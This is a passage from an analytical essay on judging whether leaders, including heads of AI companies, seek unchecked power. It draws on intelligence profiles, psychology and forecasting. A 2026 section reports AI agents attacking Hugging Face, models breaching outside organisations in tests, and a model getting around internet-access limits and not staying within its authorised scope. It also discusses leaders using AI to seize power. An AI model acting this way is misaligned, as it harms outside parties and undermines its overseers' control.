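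A fairer test is to compare specific claims with later events. Readers can do this with a separate biographical profile of Begin from July 1977, which the CIA released in *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013). Its writer correctly expected Begin to resist giving up the West Bank, and noted his belief that meetings between leaders could change their positions. The writer also reported that Begin had left open only minor concessions in the Sinai, but he returned the whole peninsula to Egypt under the 1979 peace treaty.

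Many observers underestimated Sadat when he became president in 1970, assuming that he was too weak and politically inept to succeed. In May 1973 American analysts recognised that he might attack Israel even if he expected to lose, because doing nothing could hurt him more at home. But they did not predict a war, and he attacked that October.

### Hitler, Castro and Saddam Hussein

In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, obtained two studies of Adolf Hitler, one by the psychoanalyst Walter Langer and one by the Harvard psychologist Henry Murray. Langer used more than 1,000 pages of published accounts, interviews with refugees and Hitler's own writing, according to Powers in *Aristide’s File*. Langer thought suicide was Hitler's most plausible response to defeat, and Hitler killed himself in April 1945.

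The prediction of Hitler's suicide was impressive because, as Tsao points out, cornered autocrats rarely kill themselves. But Murray, who listed suicide among eight possible endings, noted that Hitler had often vowed to kill himself if his plans failed. Someone who simply believed him could have made the same forecast. Both men also made elaborate claims about Hitler's sexual life, and being right about the suicide doesn't confirm any of them.

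The CIA's psychiatric staff profiled Fidel Castro in December 1961 without examining him. They wrote that he had a "hunger for power" and a constant need to extend it by overthrowing authority. They also thought he was so unstable that certain kinds of psychological pressure could easily affect him. Criticism, they believed, could make him partly lose contact with reality.

Castro ruled Cuba until illness forced him to hand over power in 2006. His long rule fits the claim about power, but by the time of the profile he had already led a successful revolution, governed for almost three years and refused to hold elections, so any newspaper reader could have reached the same conclusion. The claim about his instability was more useful to the American government, which was looking for ways to bring him down, but it held up poorly. Castro survived an embargo, repeated assassination plots and the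 collapse of the Soviet Union, his main ally.

Post profiled Saddam Hussein for a congressional committee in 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. By then Post had left the CIA and was teaching at George Washington University. He argued that Saddam was not psychotic, sought unlimited power and put survival first. He expected Saddam to avoid a fight to the death if there was a way out, but to be extremely dangerous if cornered.

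Saddam did not leave Kuwait by the deadline in January 1991. He fought, lost, accepted a ceasefire and stayed in power for another 12 years. This fits Post's description, but an early withdrawal would have fit too, because Post had not specified what Saddam would regard as a way out. The claim that Saddam wanted unlimited power was well founded, but it was no longer a forecast, because he had already been president for 11 years and had executed many of his rivals.

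In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was continuing its banned weapons programmes and, unless stopped, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They relied on Saddam's past deceptions, purchases of aluminium tubes and the claims of defectors. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. They thought he had left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran. The analysts had mistaken behaviour that came partly from fear for evidence of a hidden arsenal. Tapes of Saddam's private meetings were captured too late to help them.

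Post's view of Saddam's personality held up better in 2003. Saddam rejected an American ultimatum to go into exile, then went into hiding. He neither killed himself nor fought to the end, and soldiers captured him alive that December.

### The Aristide file

The CIA's file on Jean-Bertrand Aristide is unusual because it dealt directly with how a leader would use power at home. Haitians elected Aristide president in December 1990, and the army overthrew him about nine months later. In October 1993, while President Bill Clinton was trying to return him to office, the CIA gave members of Congress its secret assessment of him.

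According to Powers, the file's main claims were that doctors in Canada had treated Aristide for manic depression, that he had urged his followers to murder opponents, and that he was not really committed to democracy. Aristide denied all of it and challenged the CIA to produce a doctor or a prescription. The hospital concerned said he had never been a patient there. A White House spokesman called him "rational and responsible".

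A former CIA officer told Powers that the analysts had used public material, and that the file was secret only because the CIA had compiled it. A reader who assumed that a secret document rested on secret evidence would have trusted it too much. People who wanted to keep Aristide out of office also found the file useful and leaked parts of it.

American troops returned Aristide to Haiti in October 1994. Some of his supporters wanted him to stay three more years to make up for his time in exile, but the constitution barred him from serving two terms in a row. He handed over to an elected successor, René Préval, when his term ended in February 1996.

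His departure is evidence against the CIA's claim about his commitment to democracy, but not very strong evidence, because foreign troops were still in Haiti, the American government wanted him to leave on time, and Préval was a close ally. Aristide could also run again later, and he won in November 2000, when the main opposition parties boycotted the election. Critics accused him of using armed gangs against his opponents, which he denied. He left the country during an armed rebellion in 2004. He says American officials forced him out, and they say he resigned.

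An analyst in 1993 could have predicted something easier to check, such as whether Aristide would try to stay in office beyond February 1996. He did not try to stay.

### The Pentagon's study of Putin

In 2008, researchers working for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment claimed that Vladimir Putin had a form of autism that affected all his decisions. They based the claim on video of how he moved, and acknowledged that they could not prove it without a brain scan. Mother Jones reports that when the study became public in 2015, Putin's spokesman called the claim "stupidity not worthy of comment".

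Nobody has confirmed the claim, and American psychiatrists' ethical rules discourage diagnosing public figures from afar. Even if true, it would have helped little, because autism has no established connection with wanting to rule without limits. In 2008 Putin had just left the presidency on time, and the important question was whether he would come back. Outsiders could learn more about that from his choice of a loyal successor than from the way he walked.

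### What leaders and agencies pay attention to

A good profile can also fail because its recipient trusts something else. Yarhi-Milo (2013) read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* to find out what leaders and agencies rely on. She compared British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War with American judgements of the Soviet Union during the presidencies of Carter and Ronald Reagan.

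Political leaders relied heavily on their impressions from meetings. In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler and wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon". Other ministers pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken. Six months later German troops occupied Prague, and Chamberlain changed his mind.

Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. He also noticed actions that required Gorbachev to give up more, such as withdrawing Soviet troops from Afghanistan. But Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, thought that neither the withdrawal nor a favourable arms treaty showed that Soviet aims had changed. Weinberger was already more hostile to the Soviet Union than Reagan was, and he met Gorbachev less often.

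Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether these judgements were correct. With hindsight, Reagan was broadly right about Gorbachev and Chamberlain was disastrously wrong about Hitler. Both trusted a personal impression, so their confidence was not a good guide to whether they were right. The same applies to a journalist or investor who feels sure of an AI executive's motives after meeting him.

Intelligence agencies mostly inferred intentions from weapons. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they judged the risk of war largely from such calculations. Under Reagan, American agencies dismissed Gorbachev's arms proposals as tactics. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan revised his. Yarhi-Milo points out that their reasoning was partly circular, because they used assumptions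 about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

The agencies had a practical reason for judging rulers' intentions by their weapons. They could count missiles in satellite photographs, but the photographs didn't show what a ruler planned to do with them. An outsider studying an AI company might easily make the same mistake by counting its chips and data centres. Those show how much its leader could do, but a leader would buy them whether the aim was unchecked control or winning customers.

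American analysts also tended to treat Soviet intentions as fixed, according to a critique in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. They rarely considered that the Soviet Union might be reacting to what the United States did.

Even when an agency had a view of a foreign ruler, it could defer too easily to a leader who had met him. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, said that if the president had just met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and disagreed with the agency about him, Turner had to allow that Carter might understand Brezhnev better. But Carter, who felt that he and Brezhnev had established a frank understanding in June 1979, was shocked when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

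### Judging who wants a nuclear weapon

Nuclear programmes raise a similar problem, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, tested which clues other governments seem to act on. He paired each country that could have built a bomb between 1945 and 2000 with its neighbours and the major powers, and recorded when any of them threatened or used force against it.

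He looked at three signals that should be hard to fake: publicly promising to build a bomb, ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and investing heavily in nuclear power. He also recorded whether the leader had ever taken part in a rebellion.

| Clue | Change in the risk of a military dispute, before adjustment | Still statistically significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to build a bomb | About twice as high | No |
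| Ratified the treaty | About 40 percent lower | No |
| Invested heavily in nuclear power | Nearly 30 percent lower | No |
| Led by a former rebel | About three times as high | Yes |

The adjustment allowed for other causes of conflict, such as distance, trade, military strength and earlier disputes. Fuhrmann's explanation is that governments expect former rebels to take risks and break rules, and so suspect them of wanting nuclear weapons.

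These results come from a conference paper and measure suspicion only indirectly, because a government may threaten a neighbour for many reasons, and may suspect one without threatening it. The paper also doesn't show whether the suspicions were right. Fuhrmann notes that former rebels are more aggressive on average, so a government isn't necessarily foolish to worry about them.

A rebel past is a much worse guide to whether someone will give up power. Castro, a former rebel, stayed in power for 47 years. Begin led an armed underground movement against British rule in Palestine, then lost elections for decades, and resigned as prime minister in 1983.

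### How much of this concerned power at home

Most of these studies were meant to help a government bargain with a leader, fight him or decide whether to support him.

| Leader | What the study's readers needed to know | His position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler, 1943 | How he would react to defeat | Dictator for ten years |
| Castro, 1961 | What kind of pressure might work on him | In power for almost three years |
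| Sadat and Begin, 1978 | How they would negotiate | President for eight years; prime minister for 15 months |
| Saddam Hussein, 1990 | Whether he would leave Kuwait | President for 11 years |
| Aristide, 1993 | Whether to help him return | Elected president, in exile |
| Putin, 2008 | How to deal with him | Had just moved from president to prime minister |

Hitler, Castro and Saddam Hussein had already removed most of the limits on their power when analysts profiled them. It was reasonable to call them power-hungry, but that doesn't show whether the analysts would have recognised the same ambition before it was obvious. Only the Aristide file addressed a leader's commitment to democracy before he had shown what he would do at the end of a term.

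Sadat's and Begin's later conduct shows how much a good negotiating profile can leave unanswered. In 1980 Sadat had Egypt's constitution changed so that a president could serve more than two terms, and in September 1981 he had more than 1,500 critics and opponents arrested, saying he was preventing religious conflict. The CIA had described a man who overrode his advisers and avoided bad news. That might have been a warning, but the same confidence had led him to go to Jerusalem to make peace. Begin's biographical profile mentioned his "strong, even autocratic" control of his party, yet he left office voluntarily. Carter may have been right about every word, but he could not have learned from 13 days of negotiation what either man would do about limits on his own power.

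### Whether anyone has kept score

Neither Post nor Tsao says how many profiles turned out to be right. The CIA may have kept a secret count. Without it, we know mainly about the profiles that the agency was proud of and those that embarrassed it, and we can't calculate an error rate from them.

Researchers have measured the accuracy of other kinds of intelligence. In a comparison described in a Good Authority article, American agencies tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War most accurately, followed by British agencies and then those of East and West Germany. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them quite accurate, and if anything too cautious. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) calls the prediction record of the CIA's Office of National Estimates "decidedly mixed". These results concern weapons and political events,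 so they don't show how well psychiatrists read a ruler's motives.

Profiles are harder to score because their predictions are often vague. According to a study mentioned in Post's article, Bolivian president René Barrientos's need to prove himself as a man would probably make him "burn himself out before his time". Soon afterwards he flew his helicopter into a power line and died. Post told the story partly as a joke, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether the prediction came true.

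To score predictions about whether rulers will seek more power at home, an agency would have to ask its analysts for specific forecasts, such as the probability that a president will try to extend his term within five years. It would also need to include presidents nobody was worried about, and compare the analysts' answers with a simple base rate, such as Versteeg and colleagues' finding that outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reach the end of their final term try to stay in office.

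## Personal disposition or the pressure of the situation

A person's disposition is what they bring to a role, and their situation is the set of pressures that would move almost anyone in that role. When American analysts misread Saddam Hussein's vagueness about his weapons, they attributed to his disposition something his situation helped to produce. Outsiders can easily make the same mistake about the heads of AI companies, because intense competition can make people look ambitious.

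### Essays that somebody else had ordered

*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) measured how strong this tendency is. The researchers gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and said it came from another student's political science exam. They told some of the students that the exam question had let the writer choose a side, and the others that it had assigned him one. Each student then estimated the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

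| Average estimate of the writer's opinion | Writer chose the side | Exam question set the side |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| Essay against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |

The order only halved the gap between the two estimates, from 42 points to 21 in the last column. The gap should have been small, because a writer who follows orders reveals very little about his opinion. In a second experiment, which used speeches for a student debate, the order again halved the gap, from 35 points to 18. The readers knew about the order and said that the writer had very little choice. Some of them had just written a speech on an assigned side themselves, which made no systematic difference.

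The essays may have seemed too well informed to come from someone who didn't believe them. To test this, Jones and Harris played recorded speeches about racial segregation and made it clear that the speaker had received a list of arguments. Listeners still inferred his opinion from the side he took.

Readers disagreed most about the writer who had to defend Castro. Some believed his words, while others ignored them almost completely. In the debate experiment, readers' guesses about this writer closely followed their own opinions of Castro, although this result comes from only seven people. It suggests that people may rely on what they already think when words and circumstances support different conclusions.

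The effect appears on more than one topic, and psychologists replicated it for more than 30 years, according to *Possible Explanations*, a Carleton College teaching page. But some conditions weaken it. In 1990 Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller showed that readers stopped taking an essay at face value when they suspected the writer of trying to please somebody. Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett (1998) found the effect in both Korea and the United States, but Koreans who had first written an assigned essay themselves made more allowance for the writer's situation.

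These experiments show only that readers gave the writer's instructions less weight than they seemed to deserve. They can't show that readers misjudged a real person, because Jones and Harris made the writer up.

### Rivals who seem to act by choice

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar mistake among statesmen in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Governments tend to see a rival's acts as planned and hostile, and their own as forced on them and obviously defensive. Jervis quotes John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, saying that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew the Americans were not aggressors. If Dulles believed this, he would have thought the Soviets had nothing to fear and read any Soviet military build-up as ambition.

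Bertram Malle (2006) combined 173 studies and found almost no overall tendency for people to explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. The tendency did appear when people explained bad events. This fits Jervis's cases, because governments mostly have to explain acts that alarm somebody.

OpenAI's founders started their company partly because they feared what Demis Hassabis would do with AGI. They saw their work as a response to him, but an outsider could easily have seen another ambitious group trying to build AGI first.

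### Leaders who died in office by chance

Circumstances don't explain everything either. To test whether individual leaders make a difference, researchers need cases in which a leader was replaced for reasons unrelated to how the country was doing. Elections and coups are unsuitable because a recession can cause a leader to be voted out or overthrown.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used leaders' deaths in office to test whether leaders affect economic growth. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. If leaders made no difference, a country's growth should have changed no more after these deaths than at other times. It changed significantly more, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Jones and Olken estimated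 that replacing a leader with one who is a standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

Jones and Olken found the strongest effect on growth in autocracies where few people or institutions could restrain the leader. They found no significant effect in democracies, but only 22 of the leaders who died had led one, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Monetary policy also seemed to change with the leader.

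Their next study bears more directly on the wish to concentrate power than their work on growth did. It compared successful assassinations of world leaders with failed attempts between 1875 and 2004, on the reasoning that luck often decides whether a bullet hits. Kellogg School of Management (2008) quotes Jones saying that the killing of autocrats produced "sustained moves toward democracy" on average. Such a move was about 13 percentage points more likely than after a failed attempt. At least some of these countries were autocracies partly because of the man in charge, not only because of the pressures on whoever held his post.

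Neither study identifies which leaders made the difference. *Leader Value Added* points out that people often credit Augusto Pinochet or Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew with their countries' growth, but a leader may simply have governed in good years.

Evidence about companies is more mixed. In 2003 Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed managers who moved between large American companies, and found that some habits, such as making many acquisitions, seemed to move with them. But companies often hire a new boss because they already want a change. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) therefore looked at companies whose chief executives had died, left because of illness or retired in the ordinary way, and found no unusual change in policy afterwards.

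### Whether power changes the person who holds it

A leader's disposition may change. *The Psychology of Power* (Pomeroy, 2021) reviews research on who seeks power and how power affects the people who get it. Dominant people, who have strong agendas and push to prevail over others, are the most likely to seek power and to get it, partly because confident people seem competent.

Psychologists typically study the effects of power by asking people to recall a time when they felt powerful, or by giving them the stronger position in a negotiation. People who feel powerful tend to become more optimistic and assertive, pay more attention to rewards and rely more on stereotypes, while those who feel powerless tend to become anxious and careful.

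Pomeroy extends this to heads of state. He argues that as a country grows stronger than its rivals, its leaders become more hawkish, whatever their personalities were before. His examples, the First World War, the Korean War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, make the idea plausible but don't test it. Feeling stronger than another country is also different from feeling unconstrained by one's own courts or board.

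Several well-known findings about power have also failed to replicate:

- In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw an E on their own foreheads. A third of those who had recalled having power drew it so that only they could read it correctly, compared with 12 percent of those who had recalled lacking power. The Many Labs 3 project repeated the test in 2016 with far more people and found no such effect.
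- In 2010 Dana Carney and colleagues reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested 200 people, who felt more powerful but showed neither effect. Carney later said she no longer believed the effects were real.
- In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Thibault Le Texier reported in 2019 that the organisers had told the guards how to behave, so the cruelty was not simply a result of having power.

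Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) ran a better test with real money. They randomly gave some leaders more followers and more options, and let each leader decide how to divide the group's earnings. Leaders with more power were more likely to enrich themselves in ways that left the group worse off. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

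Power probably changes some people, though less reliably than psychologists once thought, and nobody has measured the effect over years in a real head of state or chief executive. This possibility gives an outsider another reason to weigh recent conduct more heavily than early conduct. Even if Altman didn't want unchecked control in 2017, that is only modest evidence about what he wants after years of running OpenAI.

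### Three questions about a leader's act

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people separate character from circumstances by looking at how behaviour varies between people, settings and occasions. An outsider can turn this into three questions about something a leader did:

1. Would others in the same post do this?
2. Does this person do it in other posts?
3. Do they keep doing it when the pressure lifts?

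An act reveals little about a chief executive's disposition if almost any other chief executive would have done the same. Altman's return to OpenAI after his dismissal is an example.

Elon Musk's record shows why it helps to compare a leader's conduct in several positions. He sought control or strong influence at OpenAI, Tesla and SpaceX. These companies had different investors and problems, so his preference for control is probably part of his disposition. But he asked for less control at Tesla than at SpaceX, so he didn't insist on complete control everywhere.

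Zia ul-Haq illustrates the third question because he kept power in Pakistan long after the death of Bhutto, whom he had reason to fear.

Comparing a leader with others in the same post can mislead if they all share a motive. If only people who want unchecked control ever reach a certain office, they would all behave alike, and an outsider might wrongly blame the office. When everyone does the same thing, the act doesn't distinguish between them, but the comparison can't show whether the job or a shared motive caused it.

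### What the AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Because competition had also led OpenAI to make such a change, Anthropic's decision is weak evidence that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in particular cares more about winning than about keeping his promise.

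OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Both companies paused some of their work in August. That month Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

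In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns and implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

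Others in the industry were already asking for a slowdown before Amodei published his September essay. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI had appealed for a slowdown days earlier. Altman had told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication on 12 September, hours that Berkowitz (2026) called "startling" in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

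On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model until at least January. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

| Choice | Who made it | Ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept developing advanced models overall | All of them | Rivals would overtake a company that stopped |
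| Held back a model or some training over safety | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | A disobedient AI system can harm its owner too |
| Supported a slower pace for the industry | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI | Caution costs less if rivals are cautious too |
| Doubted that the industry needed to slow down | Meta | A company that is behind wants to catch up |
| Delayed training without a new incident | Anthropic | A company that is ahead can better afford a delay |

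Most of the companies made the choices in the first three rows, so those choices reveal little about any one leader. The last two rows distinguish Meta and Anthropic from the others, but the companies faced different pressures. Meta's models trailed those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the difference may reflect each company's competitive position. A reputation for caution could also help Anthropic's planned share sale.

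Even a sincere delay in releasing a model is mostly evidence of caution. Someone who planned to seize power with AI would need systems that obey him, so he would also hold back a model that escapes its limits. Shelving a public release also leaves a company's leaders free to use the model themselves, which is one of the dangers Forethought describes.

Restrictions on a company's own use of its models are therefore more relevant. OpenAI's September pause covered both the training of its most capable models and their use with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. But Amodei thinks the law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He presents Anthropic's measures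 as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Either competition or a wish to keep his options open could explain why he accepts less than a quarter of the delay he recommends for everyone.

It also matters who would enforce the limits. Diario TI reports that under Amodei's proposed law, regulators could block a company from training, releasing or internally using a model. The law would constrain him if it passed, but until then his support for it commits him to little.

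OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and safeguards that companies must demonstrate before they pass each threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, left "society" to decide how far AI should go, which is vaguer than naming a regulator. Altman wrote that limits were "not a natural position for me", in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This admission makes him slightly more believable, but he could write it without giving anything up.

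The companies also all seem to have trouble keeping their promises. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says they have let outside evaluators in but not given them the full employee-like access they promised. He thinks protecting trade secrets is part of the reason. Any company would want to do that, so this shortfall doesn't tell us much about Amodei or Altman. It would be more revealing if one of them kept evaluators from seeing records of his own use of the models.

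### Whether motives matter if anyone would do the same

A leader's motives matter less when competition pushes every leader to the same act. Replacing a chief executive won't slow the race if his successor would face the same rivals, so common rules would help more than a kinder successor. OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

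But leaders who act alike under pressure may act differently once it lifts. Suppose that two companies can each slow down or race, and that a cautious leader and an ambitious one value the results as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Result | Value to a cautious leader | Value to an ambitious leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies slow down | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival slows down | 3 | 4 |
| Neither slows down | 2 | 2 |
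| Only the leader's company slows down | 1 | 1 |

If the cautious leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance the rival will slow down, slowing is worth 1.6 to him on average and racing is worth 2.2, so he races. The ambitious leader races too, and an outsider can't tell them apart. Suppose inspectors raise the chance to 90 percent. For the cautious leader, slowing is now worth 3.7 and racing 2.9, so he slows down. The ambitious leader still races, because racing is worth 3.8 to him and slowing 2.8.

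Leaders also help create the pressures they complain about. Musk and Amodei each added a competitor to the race by starting a rival company after leaving OpenAI. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but argues that a leading company can also get its rivals to adopt safer practices. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought was right.

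Jones and Olken's results suggest that a leader's character matters most when few people can restrain him. Competitors are one restraint on the head of an AI company. If one company got so far ahead that its rivals didn't matter, its leader could no longer cite the race as his reason for refusing to let anyone overrule him.

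## Combining the evidence into one judgement

Outsiders usually have several pieces of evidence about a leader, such as a fight over votes, an old email and a former colleague's complaint. We can multiply the likelihood ratios of these pieces if they are independent, meaning that among leaders with the same motive, finding one piece doesn't make another more likely.

As an invented example, suppose that 5 percent of comparable leaders want unchecked control, which is odds of 1 to 19. We then learn three independent facts about one of them, with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 1.5. Multiplying the odds by all three ratios gives 9 to 19, or about 32 percent. Reassuring evidence goes into the same calculation. If the leader also gave a committee the power to halt his releases, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the odds fall to 4.5 to 19, or about 19 percent.

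### When several sources repeat one informant

Suppose the three items are a newspaper article, a court filing and a book, all based on the same informant's account. Only the strongest should count, because the other two would exist whether or not the informant was right. The odds are then 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 percent.

Many cases fall in between. If the book's author also found a new witness, we might give the book a ratio of 1.3 and multiply it by the first ratio of 3, which gives a probability of about 17 percent. For each new item, we have to ask how strongly it points to the motive once we know the earlier ones.

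The complaints about Altman show how one person's account can spread. Murati claimed that he misled her about whether a model could skip the internal safety board. Sutskever included this claim in his 2023 memo to the directors. Keach Hagey described it in a *Wall Street Journal* article in March 2025 and in her book about Altman, and Murati repeated it in testimony for the 2026 trial. All four sources describe one conversation between Murati and Altman, though a reader could easily mistake them for independent evidence.

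Sutskever could add little to Murati's account. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed this. His memo also included an unflattering claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer, which he had heard only from Murati and never asked Brockman about.

The case against Altman also rests on sources other than Murati. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner said on a podcast, quoted by Fortune (2024), that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when the directors were concerned, and that after years of this they could not believe him. Screenshots are also direct evidence of what somebody wrote, although Murati chose which ones to pass on. Murati, Sutskever and the outside directors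 could reasonably count as three sources, but not fully independent ones, because they compared notes before the dismissal. Altman denies being dishonest, and even three independent accounts of dishonesty would be only weak evidence that he wants unchecked control.

People are bad at noticing this kind of repetition. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* tested 78 American adults on 60 real claims, using imitation social media posts. Most were about equally persuaded whether the people who agreed had used separate sources or the same ones. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues report in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* that only 23 percent consistently gave more weight to separate sources.

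Connor Desai and colleagues ran their own experiments with more repetition. They showed people up to ten posts about genetically modified crops, with either a different expert in each or the same expert in all of them. Confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups over the first few posts. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. This is somewhat encouraging, but the repeated expert's name was printed on every post, whereas newspaper readers often can't tell that two anonymous sources are the same person.

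### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts structured methods for weighing evidence. Richards Heuer of the CIA designed one of the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), to stop analysts from looking only for support for the explanation they already favour. The analyst makes a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that fits them all equally well. She then adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation and chooses the one whose total is closest to zero.

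Ignoring the positive ratings can lead to odd results. Suppose an analyst rates two explanations of a leader's behavior against five pieces of evidence. "He wants unchecked control" scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while "he cares only about the product" scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second explanation as more likely because its negative ratings total −1 rather than −2, although almost nothing supports it. The ratings come from an example in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018). ACH also has no step for the base rate. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that its results can differ from a correct probability calculation when the explanations start out far from equally likely, which is a serious problem if only 5 percent of leaders have the motive.

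Mandel and colleagues tested ACH by randomly assigning 50 British intelligence analysts to use it or to work however they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four invented tribes. They knew each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics were in each, so the researchers could calculate the right answers.

| | Used ACH | Used any method they liked |
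|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100 percent) | 177 percent | 154 percent |
| Correlation between how useful they thought each clue was and how useful it really was | .68 | .17 |

The analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were much better at recognising which clues mattered, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Their average error was slightly larger than that of the other analysts, though the difference could be due to chance. Random answers would have been wrong by 33 points on average.

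Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared analysis of competing hypotheses with a method that takes people through the probability calculation in steps. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them handle evidence that was not independent. This is a warning for anyone who multiplies likelihood ratios. Writing the ratios down doesn't make them right, though it does let other people see and challenge them.

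American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured methods since 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistakes about Iraq's weapons. But according to RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, the agencies have made little effort to find out whether the methods work.

### Averaging independent ratings

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts much more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it further, to 9.

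Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts. Much of that benefit was random errors cancelling out, since averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers. But averaging more analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the four tribes from most to least likely, which averaging more random answers did not.

A board or newspaper could do this cheaply by having three people read the same file on a leader and write down their probabilities separately before discussing them. If they talked first, the most confident person might influence the other two, and the average would contain less information. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all three share, such as a political bias or trust in the same informant. It has also worked here only on a puzzle with known percentages, and nobody has such percentages for the motives of chief executives.

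### Forecasts that can be scored

We can check predictions about what a leader will do, even though we can't observe his motives directly. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes ways to forecast one-off political events more accurately, including choosing better forecasters, combining their answers statistically and letting them use finer probability scales.

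Forecasters have to state a numerical probability. When two researchers compared a prediction market run by American intelligence agencies with the agencies' written reports, five analysts first had to guess from the reports what probabilities the writers had meant. The researchers concluded that the market was more accurate, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed this.

A forecast also needs a deadline and an event that people on both sides would recognise. Here are some possible examples:

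| Vague claim | Forecast that can be scored |
|---|---|
| Musk wants to be impossible to remove | By the end of 2028, Tesla and SpaceX merge under a charter that lets only Class B holders remove him as chief executive |
| Altman will free himself from the nonprofit | By the end of 2028, OpenAI's nonprofit loses its power to replace the company's directors |
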